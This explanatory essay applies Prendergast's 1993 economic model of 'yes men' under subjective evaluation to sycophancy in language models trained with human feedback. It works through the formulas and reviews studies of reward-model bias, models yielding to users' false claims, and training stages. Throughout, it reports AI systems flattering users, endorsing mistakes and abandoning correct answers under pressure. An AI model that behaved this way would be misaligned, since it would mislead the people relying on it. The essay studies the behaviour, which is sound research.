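# Prendergast's "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" and sycophancy in AI systems

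## The 1993 model: why workers judged by opinion agree with the boss

Subjective evaluation means judging work by an evaluator's opinion because no objective measure of the result is available. Much office work is judged this way. Nobody can count a policy analyst's output the way a factory counts parts, so a supervisor forms an opinion of it, and pay depends on that opinion. The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that this arrangement gives a worker reason to report what the supervisor already believes, even if both are rational and neither enjoys flattery. A yes man, in Prendergast's sense, is a worker who shifts a report towards the supervisor's opinion because pay depends on that opinion.

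AI developers rely on a similar arrangement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Training then pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The resulting systems often show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people are more likely to prefer a response when it matches the user's views. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) treats such training as an economic contract, with the reward function in the place of pay. This makes the model comparable to Prendergast's worker, who also earns more by matching an opinion.

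### The set-up

A simplified illustration is enough to bring out the logic. A boss wants to know some quantity X that nobody will ever observe. The economist Robin Hanson, who restates the model in *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of the best value for a design parameter. The firm builds the part one way and never learns how the other ways would have turned out. Three pieces of information bear on X:

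- The worker's signal, w, equals X plus an error of variance a. Variance is the average squared size of an error, so a larger variance means a worse source. Effort makes a smaller.
- The boss's own opinion, m, equals X plus a separate error of variance b.
- The clue, s, is whatever the worker knows about the boss's opinion before answering: a remark in a meeting, say, or her record on earlier projects. It equals m plus added noise of variance c.

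The errors are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Both people know the variances, and neither has any prior information about X.

The boss would like to pay for accuracy, or failing that for effort, but she has no true value to compare the report with and cannot see how hard the worker tried. She can compare the report with her own opinion, m. An industrious worker's signal is on average closer to X, and so to m, than a lazy worker's, so closeness to m is a usable but noisy sign of hard work. She therefore pays more the closer the report is to m.

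### The report that earns the most

The worker could now try to estimate either X or what the boss thinks X is, but his pay depends on how well he estimates the boss's opinion.

Both have a standard solution. The best average of two independent estimates of the same thing weights each in inverse proportion to its variance, so the weight on one estimate is the other's variance divided by the sum of the two variances.

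The worker can estimate the boss's opinion, m, from the clue and from his own signal. The clue differs from m by noise of variance c. His signal differs from m because of both his own error and the boss's, which have a combined variance of a + b. His best estimate of m therefore puts weight (a + b)/(a + b + c) on the clue and the rest on his signal.

The errors are different when the worker estimates X itself. The signal's error has variance a, and the clue's error has variance b + c because the clue is two steps removed from X. An honest best estimate puts weight a/(a + b + c) on the clue.

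The difference between the two is the excess weight:

(a + b)/(a + b + c) − a/(a + b + c) = b/(a + b + c)

Suppose a = 1, b = 4 and c = 1, so that the worker is better informed than the boss and has a fairly good idea of what she thinks. His signal is 10 and the clue is 16. An honest report would give the clue a weight of one sixth and come to 11, but he earns the most by giving it a weight of five sixths and reporting 15.

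The honest report is 11, though, not 10, because the boss has seen something too, and a worker who has picked up a hint of it should use it. Research on language models draws the same distinction. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt that reveals a user's view may also introduce valid evidence, so a model that moves towards that view may be updating rationally. *Pander Score* (2026) counts as pandering only the support for a claim that follows the user's apparent stance beyond what any new evidence from the user justifies. This is close to excess weight, except that in the model above the evaluator's opinion alone already counts as evidence.

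If b is zero, the boss is always right, so the excess weight vanishes and guessing her opinion is the same task as finding the truth. Conformity does harm only where the boss can be wrong, and the harm grows as her opinion becomes less accurate. Expertise does not prevent conformity. If a is zero, the worker knows X exactly and the honest weight on the clue is zero, but the best-paid report still gives the clue a weight of b/(b + c). With the numbers above, a worker who knows that the answer is 10 reports 14.8.

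### What the boss loses

A boss who understands this can try to undo it. In the example, the report is (w + 5s)/6, so if she knew the clue, s, she could recover the worker's signal, w, by multiplying the report by six and subtracting 5s. But she knows m, which the clue only approximates, and if she subtracts 5m instead, she gets the worker's signal plus five times the noise in the clue.

Suppose the report is 15. If the boss's opinion is 16, as the clue suggested, she computes 90 − 80 and correctly recovers 10. If her opinion is 17, she gets 5, and if it is 15, she gets 15. When the worker's guess about her opinion is off by one, her reading of the worker is off by five.

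The boss recovers the signal with an error variance of 1 + 25 = 26, compared with 1 if the worker had reported w. (The general expression is a + (a + b)²/c.) When she combines the recovered signal with her own opinion, her final error variance is 3.47. It would have been 0.8 if he had reported w, and 4 without him. His error variance is a quarter of hers, but she gets only a sixth of the improvement he could have brought. Honest use of the clue would add very little error. From a report of 11, she could recover the signal with an error variance of 1.04, which would make her final error variance 0.83.

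The boss loses information and knows it, but her corrected estimate is still right on average, so she is not systematically misled.

### Effort against honesty

The paper's central problem is that if the firm stops paying for agreement, the worker has no reason to work. In Prendergast's account, the worker's desire to conform comes from the firm's need to motivate effort. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, summarise the implication as a trade-off between inducing effort and inducing truthful reports, although they argue that a better contract removes it.

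Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Using the same numbers, suppose a worker on flat pay makes no special effort, so his signal has variance 4 rather than 1, but he reports it honestly. The boss then combines his signal with her own, which is equally good, and ends with an error variance of 2. That is better than the 3.47 she gets from a hard-working yes man, and she saves the bonus.

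This depends on how well the worker can guess her opinion. If the clue is vague, with variance 25, the best-paid report relies on it much less. The boss can then recover the signal with variance 2, and her final estimate has variance 1.33. Paying by closeness is then better, provided that the bonus costs less than the extra accuracy is worth.

The table compares these cases. Its last column uses an assumption from de Bettignies and Zabojnik's *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (2013) that a project can succeed only if the firm's estimate falls within a fixed distance of the truth. They describe this specification as similar to Prendergast's. The distance here is 1.

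| Arrangement | Error variance of the signal the boss recovers | Her final error variance | Chance of landing within 1 of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | none | 4.00 | 38% |
| Effort, signal passed on as it stands | 1 | 0.80 | 74% |
| Effort, pay by closeness, good clue (c = 1) | 26 | 3.47 | 41% |
| Flat pay, no effort, signal passed on as it stands | 4 | 2.00 | 52% |
| Effort, pay by closeness, vague clue (c = 25) | 2 | 1.33 | 61% |

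If anything, the third row makes incentive pay look better than it is, because it assumes the worker makes the effort, and a precise clue weakens the reward for effort. The worker's pay depends on the gap between his report and m, and when he reports as well as he can, the expected squared gap is c(a + b)/(a + b + c). With no clue, effort that cuts a from 4 to 1 narrows the squared gap from 8 to 5, a gain of 3. With the good clue, the same effort narrows it from 0.89 to 0.83, a gain one fifty-fourth as large. If pay falls in proportion to the squared gap, the boss would need a rate 54 times as steep to make the same effort worthwhile. A worker who knows exactly what the boss thinks can repeat it back and collect full pay for no work.

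She should therefore keep her opinion to herself until the report is in. Hanson draws the same conclusion, but objects that real bosses with yes men usually do the reverse. De Bettignies and Zabojnik also find that a manager may prefer to conceal what she knows, though the worker in their model has no reason to flatter her, because he gains only if her final estimate is close to the truth. She may still prefer concealment because her information makes his effort matter less. They add that a worker who knows what the manager knows can direct his search better and avoid rediscovering it, which the illustration leaves out. If this benefit is large enough, sharing her information strengthens his incentives.

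### How the illustration compares with the paper

The two agree on the central point. De Bettignies and Zabojnik write that Prendergast's worker earns his reward when his report is close enough to the manager's estimate, and that the paper is mainly about his incentive to bias the report towards that estimate. A bonus for coming "close enough" differs slightly from pay that rises smoothly with closeness, but the worker reports the same number under both. His beliefs about m form a symmetric bell curve, and the middle of that curve is both the number most likely to fall within a given distance of m and the number that minimises the expected squared gap.

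Assuming no prior information is a stronger simplification. De Bettignies and Zabojnik, for instance, start their model from a prior belief that both sides share. Adding one here changes the honest estimate but does not remove the distortion. Whatever the prior, the best-paid report lies a fraction b/(b + c) of the way from the honest estimate to the clue. In the example, that is four fifths of the way from 11 to 16, or 15. If both sides had begun with a prior centred on 10 with variance 1, the honest report would be about 10.5 and the best-paid one 14.9.

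Economists usually say incentive pay is costly because it makes income uncertain, and workers who dislike uncertainty want compensation for bearing it. That cost disappears if the worker is risk neutral and cares only about average pay. Prendergast finds that the incentive to conform causes inefficiency even then, and the calculations above showed a loss without assuming risk aversion. Similarly, Prendergast and Topel (1993) find in *Favoritism in Organizations* that when supervisors play favourites, firms make pay less sensitive to performance even if workers are risk neutral. They also warn that monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can create yes men.

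Finally, Prendergast concludes that the desire to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. The illustration suggests one way this could happen. De Bettignies and Zabojnik use the term "implicit authority" for the weight a manager gives the worker's opinion in her decisions. That weight is 0.8 when the worker reports the signal unchanged. It drops to 0.13 with the yes man's report, so the boss reasonably relies almost entirely on her own less accurate opinion.

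The argument relies more than it seems to on the assumption that a worker with nothing at stake tells the truth. Flat pay preserves honesty only if he does, because every report earns the same and self-interest gives him no reason to prefer the true one. The model also has to assume that his preference for the truth is weak, since in the illustration the smallest bonus moves his report all the way from 11 to 15. If honesty mattered to him as much as the money, he would report 13, and the boss could then recover his signal with variance 2 instead of 26, a far larger gain than the halfway report suggests. The size of the loss is therefore quite sensitive to how much the worker minds misreporting, more so than the direction of the result.

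Not every model of this kind leads to flat pay. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins study employees who compete for promotion and find that they agree too much when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives later. In that case, the firm may respond by raising the stakes, for example with a larger pay rise on promotion.

Later writers sometimes attribute more than this to the 1993 paper. McEntire (2025), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, fairly cites Prendergast for the point that yes men come from the incentive structure, not from bad character. But in McEntire's version, the subordinate also fears that his reasoning will be audited and his competence doubted. The result doesn't depend on either fear, since the worker in the illustration faces no audit and the boss may think highly of him.

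Prendergast's 1999 survey of the field, *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, found considerable evidence that people respond to pay for performance, but less evidence that firms design contracts as the theory predicts. These findings support the first half of the yes-man argument, that workers respond to financial incentives, more than the second, that firms see the problem and flatten pay to avoid it. The survey also concluded that economists still knew little about how firms provide incentives to workers whose output is hard to measure, the kind of workers the 1993 model describes.

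## The case for applying the model to AI trained on human feedback

RLHF is a form of subjective evaluation, because for many requests nobody has a correct answer to compare a chatbot's reply with. Most parts of the firm in Prendergast's model therefore have a fairly close counterpart in RLHF.

| In the firm | In RLHF |
|---|---|
| The worker | The AI system |
| The boss | The rater |
| Pay | The rating, which the reward model turns into a score |
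| The unknown quantity, X | The correct answer, or the best advice |
| The worker's signal, w | Whatever the AI system can work out for itself |
| The boss's opinion, m | What the rater believes when judging the answer |
| The clue, s | Opinions stated or implied in the prompt |

Effort is the part of the model that fits AI least well, because an AI system does not decide how hard to work. But ratings are similar to the bonus in their effect, since they encourage more useful answers and also reward agreement.

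In the firm, the worker's clue is about the boss's opinion. The clue in a prompt is about the user's opinion, and the rater may be someone else. If the user's and rater's errors are unrelated, the user's opinion helps an AI system estimate the correct answer but not which way the rater will be wrong. The system's best guess at the rater's opinion is then its best estimate of the truth, so the excess weight on the user's opinion is zero. The comparison therefore works best where the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, or where raters tend to share users' misconceptions.

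### Why training needs no intention to please

The worker in Prendergast's model thinks about what the boss believes and shades his report to match. An AI system can learn to shade its answers in a similar way without any such reasoning, because training makes highly rated answers more likely, whatever the reason for the rating.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate the effect exactly for an idealised version of RLHF. In this version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours answers with higher rewards. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one.

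Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers before training, and an agreeing answer scores one point more than a correction. Training raises the share of agreeing answers to 40% with β = 1, 65% with β = 2 and 83% with β = 3. If agreeing answers score one point less instead, training with β = 1 cuts the share to 8%. The result also depends on the initial share, since a model that never agrees with the claim before training has no agreeing answers to reinforce.

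Raters do seem to reward agreement. In data from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found that raters preferred answers that matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The control matters because users are often right, which would give raters a good reason to prefer agreement. In the same study, optimising answers against a model of these preferences sometimes made them less truthful.

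That work dates from an early generation of assistants, but Shapira and colleagues found a similar bias in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as a wrong answer that the user suggested while admitting to being unsure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores. The answers that endorsed the mistake had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

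On the remaining prompts, correction scored higher, so the incentive to agree is common but far from universal. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sampling more answers made agreement more frequent on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less frequent on the others.

The best-known failure of this kind came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. The model had become so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had put too much weight on short-term preference signals. That explanation fits the account above, although it concerns how much ratings counted, not how accurate the raters were.

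### How close the formal models come to Prendergast

Shapira and colleagues prove theorems that hold for any bias in the ratings, and they suggest two sources of bias. One is that raters like answers that seem supportive. The other, which they call self-agreement, is that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and sometimes a rater shares the user's mistake. Self-agreement is essentially Prendergast's mechanism, and it doesn't require anyone to enjoy flattery or want to be misled.

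They conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. The yes-man model gives a reason to expect this, since the prompt is then a clue to the rater's opinion.

Self-agreement differs from the 1993 model in one respect. In the usual reward model, the gap in reward between two answers is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. If each rater picks the answer that matches his or her own belief, agreeing with the user therefore earns the higher reward only when more than half of the raters share the user's mistake. If 30% share it, training makes the model less sycophantic. Prendergast's worker, by contrast, shades his report whenever the boss can be wrong, because he reports a number and can move it slightly.

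This makes the 30–40% figure look rather high for self-agreement alone. Self-agreement would produce that figure only if most raters shared the user's particular mistake on about a third of the questions, and some of these were trivia questions, where people are more likely to have no idea than to share one wrong answer. Errors in the reward models could explain part of the gap, and raters who defer to the user or like agreement could explain more of it.

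Xu, Qu and colleagues' *Epistemic Traps* (2026) treats sycophancy as a rational response to flawed feedback. Its AI system either agrees with a mistaken user or gives an honest correction, with the sole aim of maximizing approval. With accurate estimates of how often raters approve of each response, it would agree exactly when agreement won approval more often. This is a simple version of the yes man's incentive, but Xu and colleagues take the raters' preference for agreement as given, whereas Prendergast shows why a boss who is honestly trying to detect good work ends up rewarding agreement.

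Their main result also depends on a flaw in the AI system's own model of its raters. In that model, if agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty must win it with probability 1 − θ. Suppose raters in fact approve of 80% of honest answers and 60% of agreeing ones. A system that has always agreed has data only on agreement, so it estimates that θ = 0.6 and that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time. It therefore keeps agreeing, and would move to honesty only if it had started out agreeing less than 75% of the time.

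In this model, sycophancy is certain to disappear only if raters approve of honest answers more than half the time and of agreeing answers less than half the time. It is not enough for raters to approve of honest answers more often than agreeing ones. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models reproduced the predicted pattern.

Prendergast's worker, by contrast, knows how accurate everyone is and conforms because he understands the pay scheme correctly. Conformity can be rational in both models, but they explain its persistence differently. Both predict honesty in the limiting case where raters always approve of the truth and never of error.

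### Three predictions

The formula for the excess weight, b/(a + b + c), makes the comparison testable. For an AI system, a measures its own error, b the rater's error, and c the noise in what the prompt reveals about the rater's opinion. Excess agreement should therefore:

- Grow when raters judge less accurately. With a and c both at 1, raising b from 1 to 4 doubles the excess weight, from 0.33 to 0.67.
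- Grow when the rater's opinion is easier to guess. With a = 1 and b = 4, cutting c from 25 to 1 raises the excess weight from 0.13 to 0.67.
- Vanish when raters judge perfectly, because b is then zero.

A developer could test the effect of accuracy directly by training the same model twice, once on ratings from people who can look up the answers and once on ratings from people who cannot. The nearest substitute is a large experiment by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026). *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* put 200 questions to eight current models with extended reasoning switched off. A scripted user then pushed a wrong answer, or a position on an open question, for three turns. The table shows the share of conversations that ended with the model endorsing the user's position, excluding those where the model endorsed it from the start. The last column is a rough judgement about raters, because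 the experiment did not vary them.

| Type of question | Model yielded | Could a rater check the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% | Easily |
| Logic puzzles, one clue refutes the claim | 6.4% | Easily |
| Logic puzzles, many clues needed | 29.7% | With difficulty |
| Quantities nobody can know | 8.0% | No |
| Contested policy | 13.1% | No |
| Personal choices | 77.0% | No |

The results for facts and puzzles fit the prediction. But claims that are hard for a rater to check are usually hard for the model too, and the model's own ignorance seems to explain most of the effect. Among the harder puzzles, models yielded in 35.5% of conversations about those they could not solve and in only 3.5% of conversations about those they could. Even an honest worker should rely on the clue when he doesn't know the answer, so most of the rise in yielding probably doesn't come from giving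 the clue too much weight.

Results on the open questions are mixed. Models yielded most on personal choices, which seem the purest case of subjective evaluation, although it is unclear what accuracy they gave up because these questions have no correct answer. They mostly held out on contested policy, even though raters cannot check those claims either. Yang and colleagues attribute this to trained rules, such as staying neutral on politics. That explanation is consistent with the yes-man model, since agreement is no longer rewarded if the developer marks it down, but the formula did not predict it. The models also varied widely on the same policy questions, from 0.4% for Grok-4.3 to 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which suggests that how each developer trains its model matters a great deal.

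There is more evidence on how easy the opinion is to guess. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which models from seven families agreed with users' wrong beliefs an average of 63.7% of the time when users simply stated their opinion. They also cite work by Atwell and colleagues showing that models move further towards a user's belief than rational updating would justify. The second finding is closer to what the formula describes because it separates giving the user's belief too much weight from using it honestly as a clue.

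The timing of concessions also fits Prendergast's model. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 84% of the concessions that lasted to the end first appeared after the user's first push. Yielding rates were 15.0% for plain repetition, 12.9% for fallacious arguments and 13.2% for emotional appeals. This is the expected pattern if concessions depend on information about the user's opinion, because the first push reveals that opinion and pleading adds no information about it. However, an AI that was merely unsure and took the user's word for it might behave the same way.

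A person's financial interests can also be a clue to what they want to hear. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight AI models whether a fictional company should cut an investment, when a cut could lift short-term income enough to earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Having the bonus at stake increased the recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points when models were told they reported to the chief executive, and by 4.3 points when they were told they reported to an outside auditor.

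The difference between them, 3.8 points, is only weakly significant. A follow-up on four models found a clearer difference, with an increase of 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to another executive. Models can evidently infer what a boss would like from the organisation chart and a pay document. But a bonus shows what the boss stands to gain rather than what the boss believes, and Prendergast's boss wants accurate advice. The experiment therefore supports the idea that many kinds of information can serve as clues more than it supports the formula.

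The prediction about perfect judging has the best support. The eight models presumably knew most of the established facts, so any yielding was excessive. Raters could have looked the facts up. The 1.3% figure is close to what the formula implies.

The results with extended reasoning are harder to explain. When Yang and colleagues reran two of the models at their maximum reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 solved all of the harder puzzles and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1%. Yielding on those puzzles fell from 19.2% to zero for Sonnet 5 and from 12.5% to zero for Luna.

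In the formula, even a worker who knows the answer exactly remains a yes man, so knowledge alone does not explain zero yielding. It suggests either that b was close to zero for such puzzles during training, as it would be if a program had checked the answers, or that the yes-man incentive was never important for them. The value of b need not be exactly zero, because someone choosing between two answers, unlike someone reporting a number, gains from conforming only if the boss is more likely than not to hold the wrong one. A count of outright concessions can also miss a partial loss of confidence, which a continuous measure such as *Pander Score* is better suited to detect.

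The model also implies that a yes man is still better than no adviser, as in the earlier example. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found something similar in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. Their chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, talking to it moved people away from those leanings on average and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The shift away from initial leanings was smaller when the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic. These results fit the idea of a report that mixes real information with excess agreement, but the experiment did not establish whether users were discounting the agreement as Prendergast's boss does.

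### Who cites the 1993 paper

AI papers that cite Prendergast's paper are hard to find. Shapira and colleagues, whose self-agreement argument is the closest to Prendergast's, do not cite it, although their references include a paper called *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*. Conlon and Schwardmann, who write for economists, do not discuss it in their review of related work. Neither do So and Imas, even though their experiment is about AI systems that report to a boss.

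Essays on AI tend to borrow the phrase "yes man" without Prendergast's model. *Yes boss the AI that always agrees with you is not helping*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four references, all on AI. John Wentworth makes the comparison at more length in *Before LLM Psychosis, There Was Yes-Man Psychosis* (2025), but credits the idea to the air force colonel John Boyd. Commenters on the post mention "board capture" and the "dictator's dilemma", and some doubt that executives with yes men lose touch with reality as badly as some chatbot users do.

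Wentworth's mechanism also differs from Prendergast's. In Wentworth's, leaders keep the people who agree with them and let the others go, so yes men accumulate even if nobody adjusts a report to earn more. RLHF also works by selection, so in that respect it is closer to Wentworth's mechanism.

McEntire cites the paper but applies it only to human organisations, with Nokia, the Challenger disaster and the Wells Fargo accounts scandal as case studies. The fears McEntire adds to the model would be awkward to extend to AI anyway, because an AI system has no career to protect. McEntire also describes organisations that drift steadily further from reality, whereas the boss in Prendergast's model knows her subordinate is a yes man and discounts what he tells her.

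One of McEntire's own propositions applies better to AI. McEntire proposes that information gets worse when the person who receives it also evaluates the sender, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture something similar about raters who write their own prompts.

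## The case that AI sycophancy has other causes

### Agreement as a yardstick or a pleasure

The boss in Prendergast's model rewards agreement because she has only her own opinion to judge by, whereas raters and users may reward it for the simpler reason that they enjoy it.

Better information stops raters from rewarding mistakes they share with the user, but not from rewarding answers for being supportive. Suppose raters give an answer one point if it matches their own belief and another half point if it supports the user. If a share q of raters hold the user's mistaken belief, an answer that endorses the mistake averages q + 0.5 points and a correction averages 1 − q. The endorsement scores higher once q exceeds 25%, whereas without the half point q would have to exceed 50%. A taste for supportive answers would help explain why the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured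 users' mistakes so often.

If the raters look up the facts, q falls to zero and the correction scores 1 point to the endorsement's 0.5. But the half point for supporting the user still decides the outcome when there is no fact to look up, such as whether a poem is any good or who was at fault in a quarrel. If supporting the user were worth more than one point, raters would prefer the endorsement even when they knew it was wrong.

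Standard tests of AI sycophancy cannot distinguish between the two causes. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found no study that measured how people perceive sycophantic answers.

A laboratory experiment on people provides better evidence. Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, put 500 students in Lyon into groups of one manager and three workers. Everyone first rated a painting, a piece of reggae and two policy proposals from 1 to 100. In each round, the workers learned the manager's rating of one of these items and answered two quiz questions. The manager, who earned a fixed wage, could look at their quiz scores and opinions before giving one worker 10 points and the others 5. In one version of the game, workers could revise their opinion before the manager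 saw it. In another, they could also revise it, but a random draw decided who got the 10 points.

When a worker and manager started with different opinions, the worker moved towards the manager's opinion in 56.6% of cases when the manager chose the winner, and in 31.6% when the winner was chosen at random. Much of the conformity, but not all, was therefore strategic. The 31.6% is a problem for Prendergast's argument for flat pay, which depends on workers telling the truth when they have nothing at stake.

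Managers did reward agreement. The table shows how many percentage points a worker's chance of winning rose if they had the best score in the group, and if their opinion was the closest to the manager's.

| Version of the game | Best score | Closest opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Workers cannot revise opinions | 33 | 23 |
| Workers can revise opinions | 31 | 10 |
| Better measure: all three workers answer the same four questions | 36 | 16 |
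| Manager's pay rises with the workers' scores | 45 | 17 |
| Revising an opinion costs the worker a point | 47 | 7 (not significant) |

The third and fourth rows combine rounds with and without revision, so the comparison is with both of the first two rows. Better measurement and performance pay increased the weight on merit but did not eliminate the reward for agreement.

Prendergast's mechanism cannot explain this, because a worker's taste in reggae doesn't indicate quiz ability and the manager could see the score. Robin and colleagues suggest that agreement helps managers choose between workers with similar scores, and that managers also like people who think as they do. Tie-breaking can't be the whole explanation, because in the first version the closest opinion was still worth 25 points when groups with a tie for the best score were excluded.

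The managers lost no money by favouring people they agreed with. Even under performance pay, their earnings depended on the total score, which the choice of winner could not change. A rater on a flat fee is in much the same position. The experiment therefore shows that people reward agreement when it doesn't affect their pay, even if they have something besides their own opinion to judge by. It doesn't show how they behave when they have only their own opinion, so both causes could operate in RLHF at once.

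### Bosses who announce their opinions

In Prendergast's model, a boss has reason to hide her opinion, but Hanson objects in the Overcoming Bias post that real bosses of yes men usually announce theirs. He offers two explanations. Bosses may need to signal dominance by showing that their subordinates fall into line. Or they may answer to higher bosses who judge them the same way, by comparing their opinions with those of their staff. A boss whose staff disagree with her would then look incompetent, so she lets them know what to say while appearing to welcome dissent. Hanson gives no data for either explanation, and one commenter asks whether yes men are a widespread problem.

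Chatbot users also reveal their opinions in prompts, but most have an ordinary reason, since someone who wants comments on an argument has to show it. A boss who knows that she pays for agreement has good reason to hide her opinion, but a chatbot's user did not design the reward and may not know that training rewarded agreement. The objection therefore weakens Prendergast's account of firms more than it weakens the comparison with AI.

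Of Hanson's explanations, pressure from higher bosses is more relevant to AI than signalling dominance, which makes little sense in a private chat. An employee who plans to show a chatbot's answer to a manager benefits if it supports a view the employee has already expressed, and might want that support even while privately doubting the view. If ratings from such users are used in training, they will reward agreement however well informed the users are.

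### Strategy and hierarchy

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) argues that human and AI sycophancy differ in kind. In its account, human sycophancy is deliberate and usually takes place within a hierarchy whose members know their rank. A chatbot has no goals or status to advance, and its role can shift from assistant to expert to confidant within one conversation. Its sycophancy comes from training data, optimisation and design choices. Skilled human flatterers also create openings for praise, while chatbots mostly wait for the user to express a view.

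The lack of intention does not seriously weaken the comparison, since Prendergast's model depends on which reports earn the most. The fact that AI sycophancy tends to appear only after the user gives a view even fits the model, since a worker with no hint of his manager's opinion cannot shade his report towards it.

But this reply leaves out effort. The firm's problem is hard because it has to pay workers to make an effort. Developers who stopped rewarding agreement might lose some helpfulness, but they would have no such effort to pay for. The incentive to conform therefore has a counterpart in AI training, but the paper's central problem, the trade-off between effort and honesty, has only a loose one.

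The reply also treats the rater and the user as the same person. Prendergast's worker slants his report towards the views of whoever sets his pay, and would have no reason to do so for a colleague with no say in it. Most users of a finished AI system are like that colleague, because their approval during a conversation does not change the reward that shaped the system. The system agrees with them anyway. A habit carried over from training could explain this, but the 1993 model does not include habits.

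### Imitation

A language model first learns to continue existing text (pretraining), much of which contains people agreeing with each other. Developers then usually train this base model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training, which includes RLHF). If a model is already sycophantic before preference training, those comparisons cannot have created the behaviour.

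Early evidence suggested that sycophancy had causes other than RLHF. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that more RLHF did not make models more sycophantic, while larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues inferred that sycophancy might be a sophisticated type of imitation. However, a 2023 rerun of one of the 2022 tests, using OpenAI's base models, found little or no sycophancy.

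*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models at successive stages of training, and suggests that part of the disagreement comes from treating two behaviours as one. The researchers tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. They measured how far a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", shifted the odds towards the named answer. Separately, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected.

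Every base model already moved towards claims in the prompt. Some of this was reasonable, since a professor's claim moved them more than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so much of the movement was hardly deference. But a user who insisted on an answer had more influence than the professor, which is harder to defend as a use of evidence.

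The tendency to give in to objections mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user asked "Are you sure?" and expressed doubt, the base models that the researchers could test largely kept their answers, while the released versions abandoned between 6% and 52% of even their most firmly held answers. When the user named an alternative, some models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones.

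Yao and colleagues call this compliance, and it is close to what the yes-man formula predicts. In the earlier example, a yes man who knows the answer exactly puts a weight of 0.80 on the clue, almost as much as the 0.83 from one who is unsure. The match is suggestive at best, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer, and one released model, Qwen2.5 Instruct, resisted much more when it was sure.

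Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, provide the strongest evidence against imitation as an explanation. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including suggested answers and wrongly labelled examples. Four of five base models switched to the wrong answer less than 5% as often as their instruction-tuned versions. The base version of Llama 3.1 switched 11 times, and the tuned version about 5,950 times. The fifth base model, Qwen 2.5, switched more often than its tuned version, possibly because its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

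These results place much of the change after pretraining, but they do not show that preference training caused it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three families of small open models after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points for OLMo 3, came from a final stage that rewards answers a program can verify. That is surprising if raters' fallible opinions are the main cause of sycophancy.

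Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 checkpoints, or saved versions, from 30 model lineages. They inserted a moral verdict into the model's previous answer and recorded whether the model reversed it. In most lineages, models yielded even before fine-tuning, and later training could raise or lower the average. In OLMo 3, stating an opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. Soon after examples of instructions and answers entered the training data, the increase was 59 points. This looks more like learning how an assistant behaves than picking up habits from human writing in general.

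Later training had more influence on which questions a model yielded on. Predicting these questions for Tülu 3 8B from its own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for a sibling trained from the same base. Two models with similar average scores can therefore fail on different questions, so an average is little help in determining what a particular training stage contributed.

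Preference training can also increase sycophancy without rewarding agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 gave up correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yet the preferred answers in its training data agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

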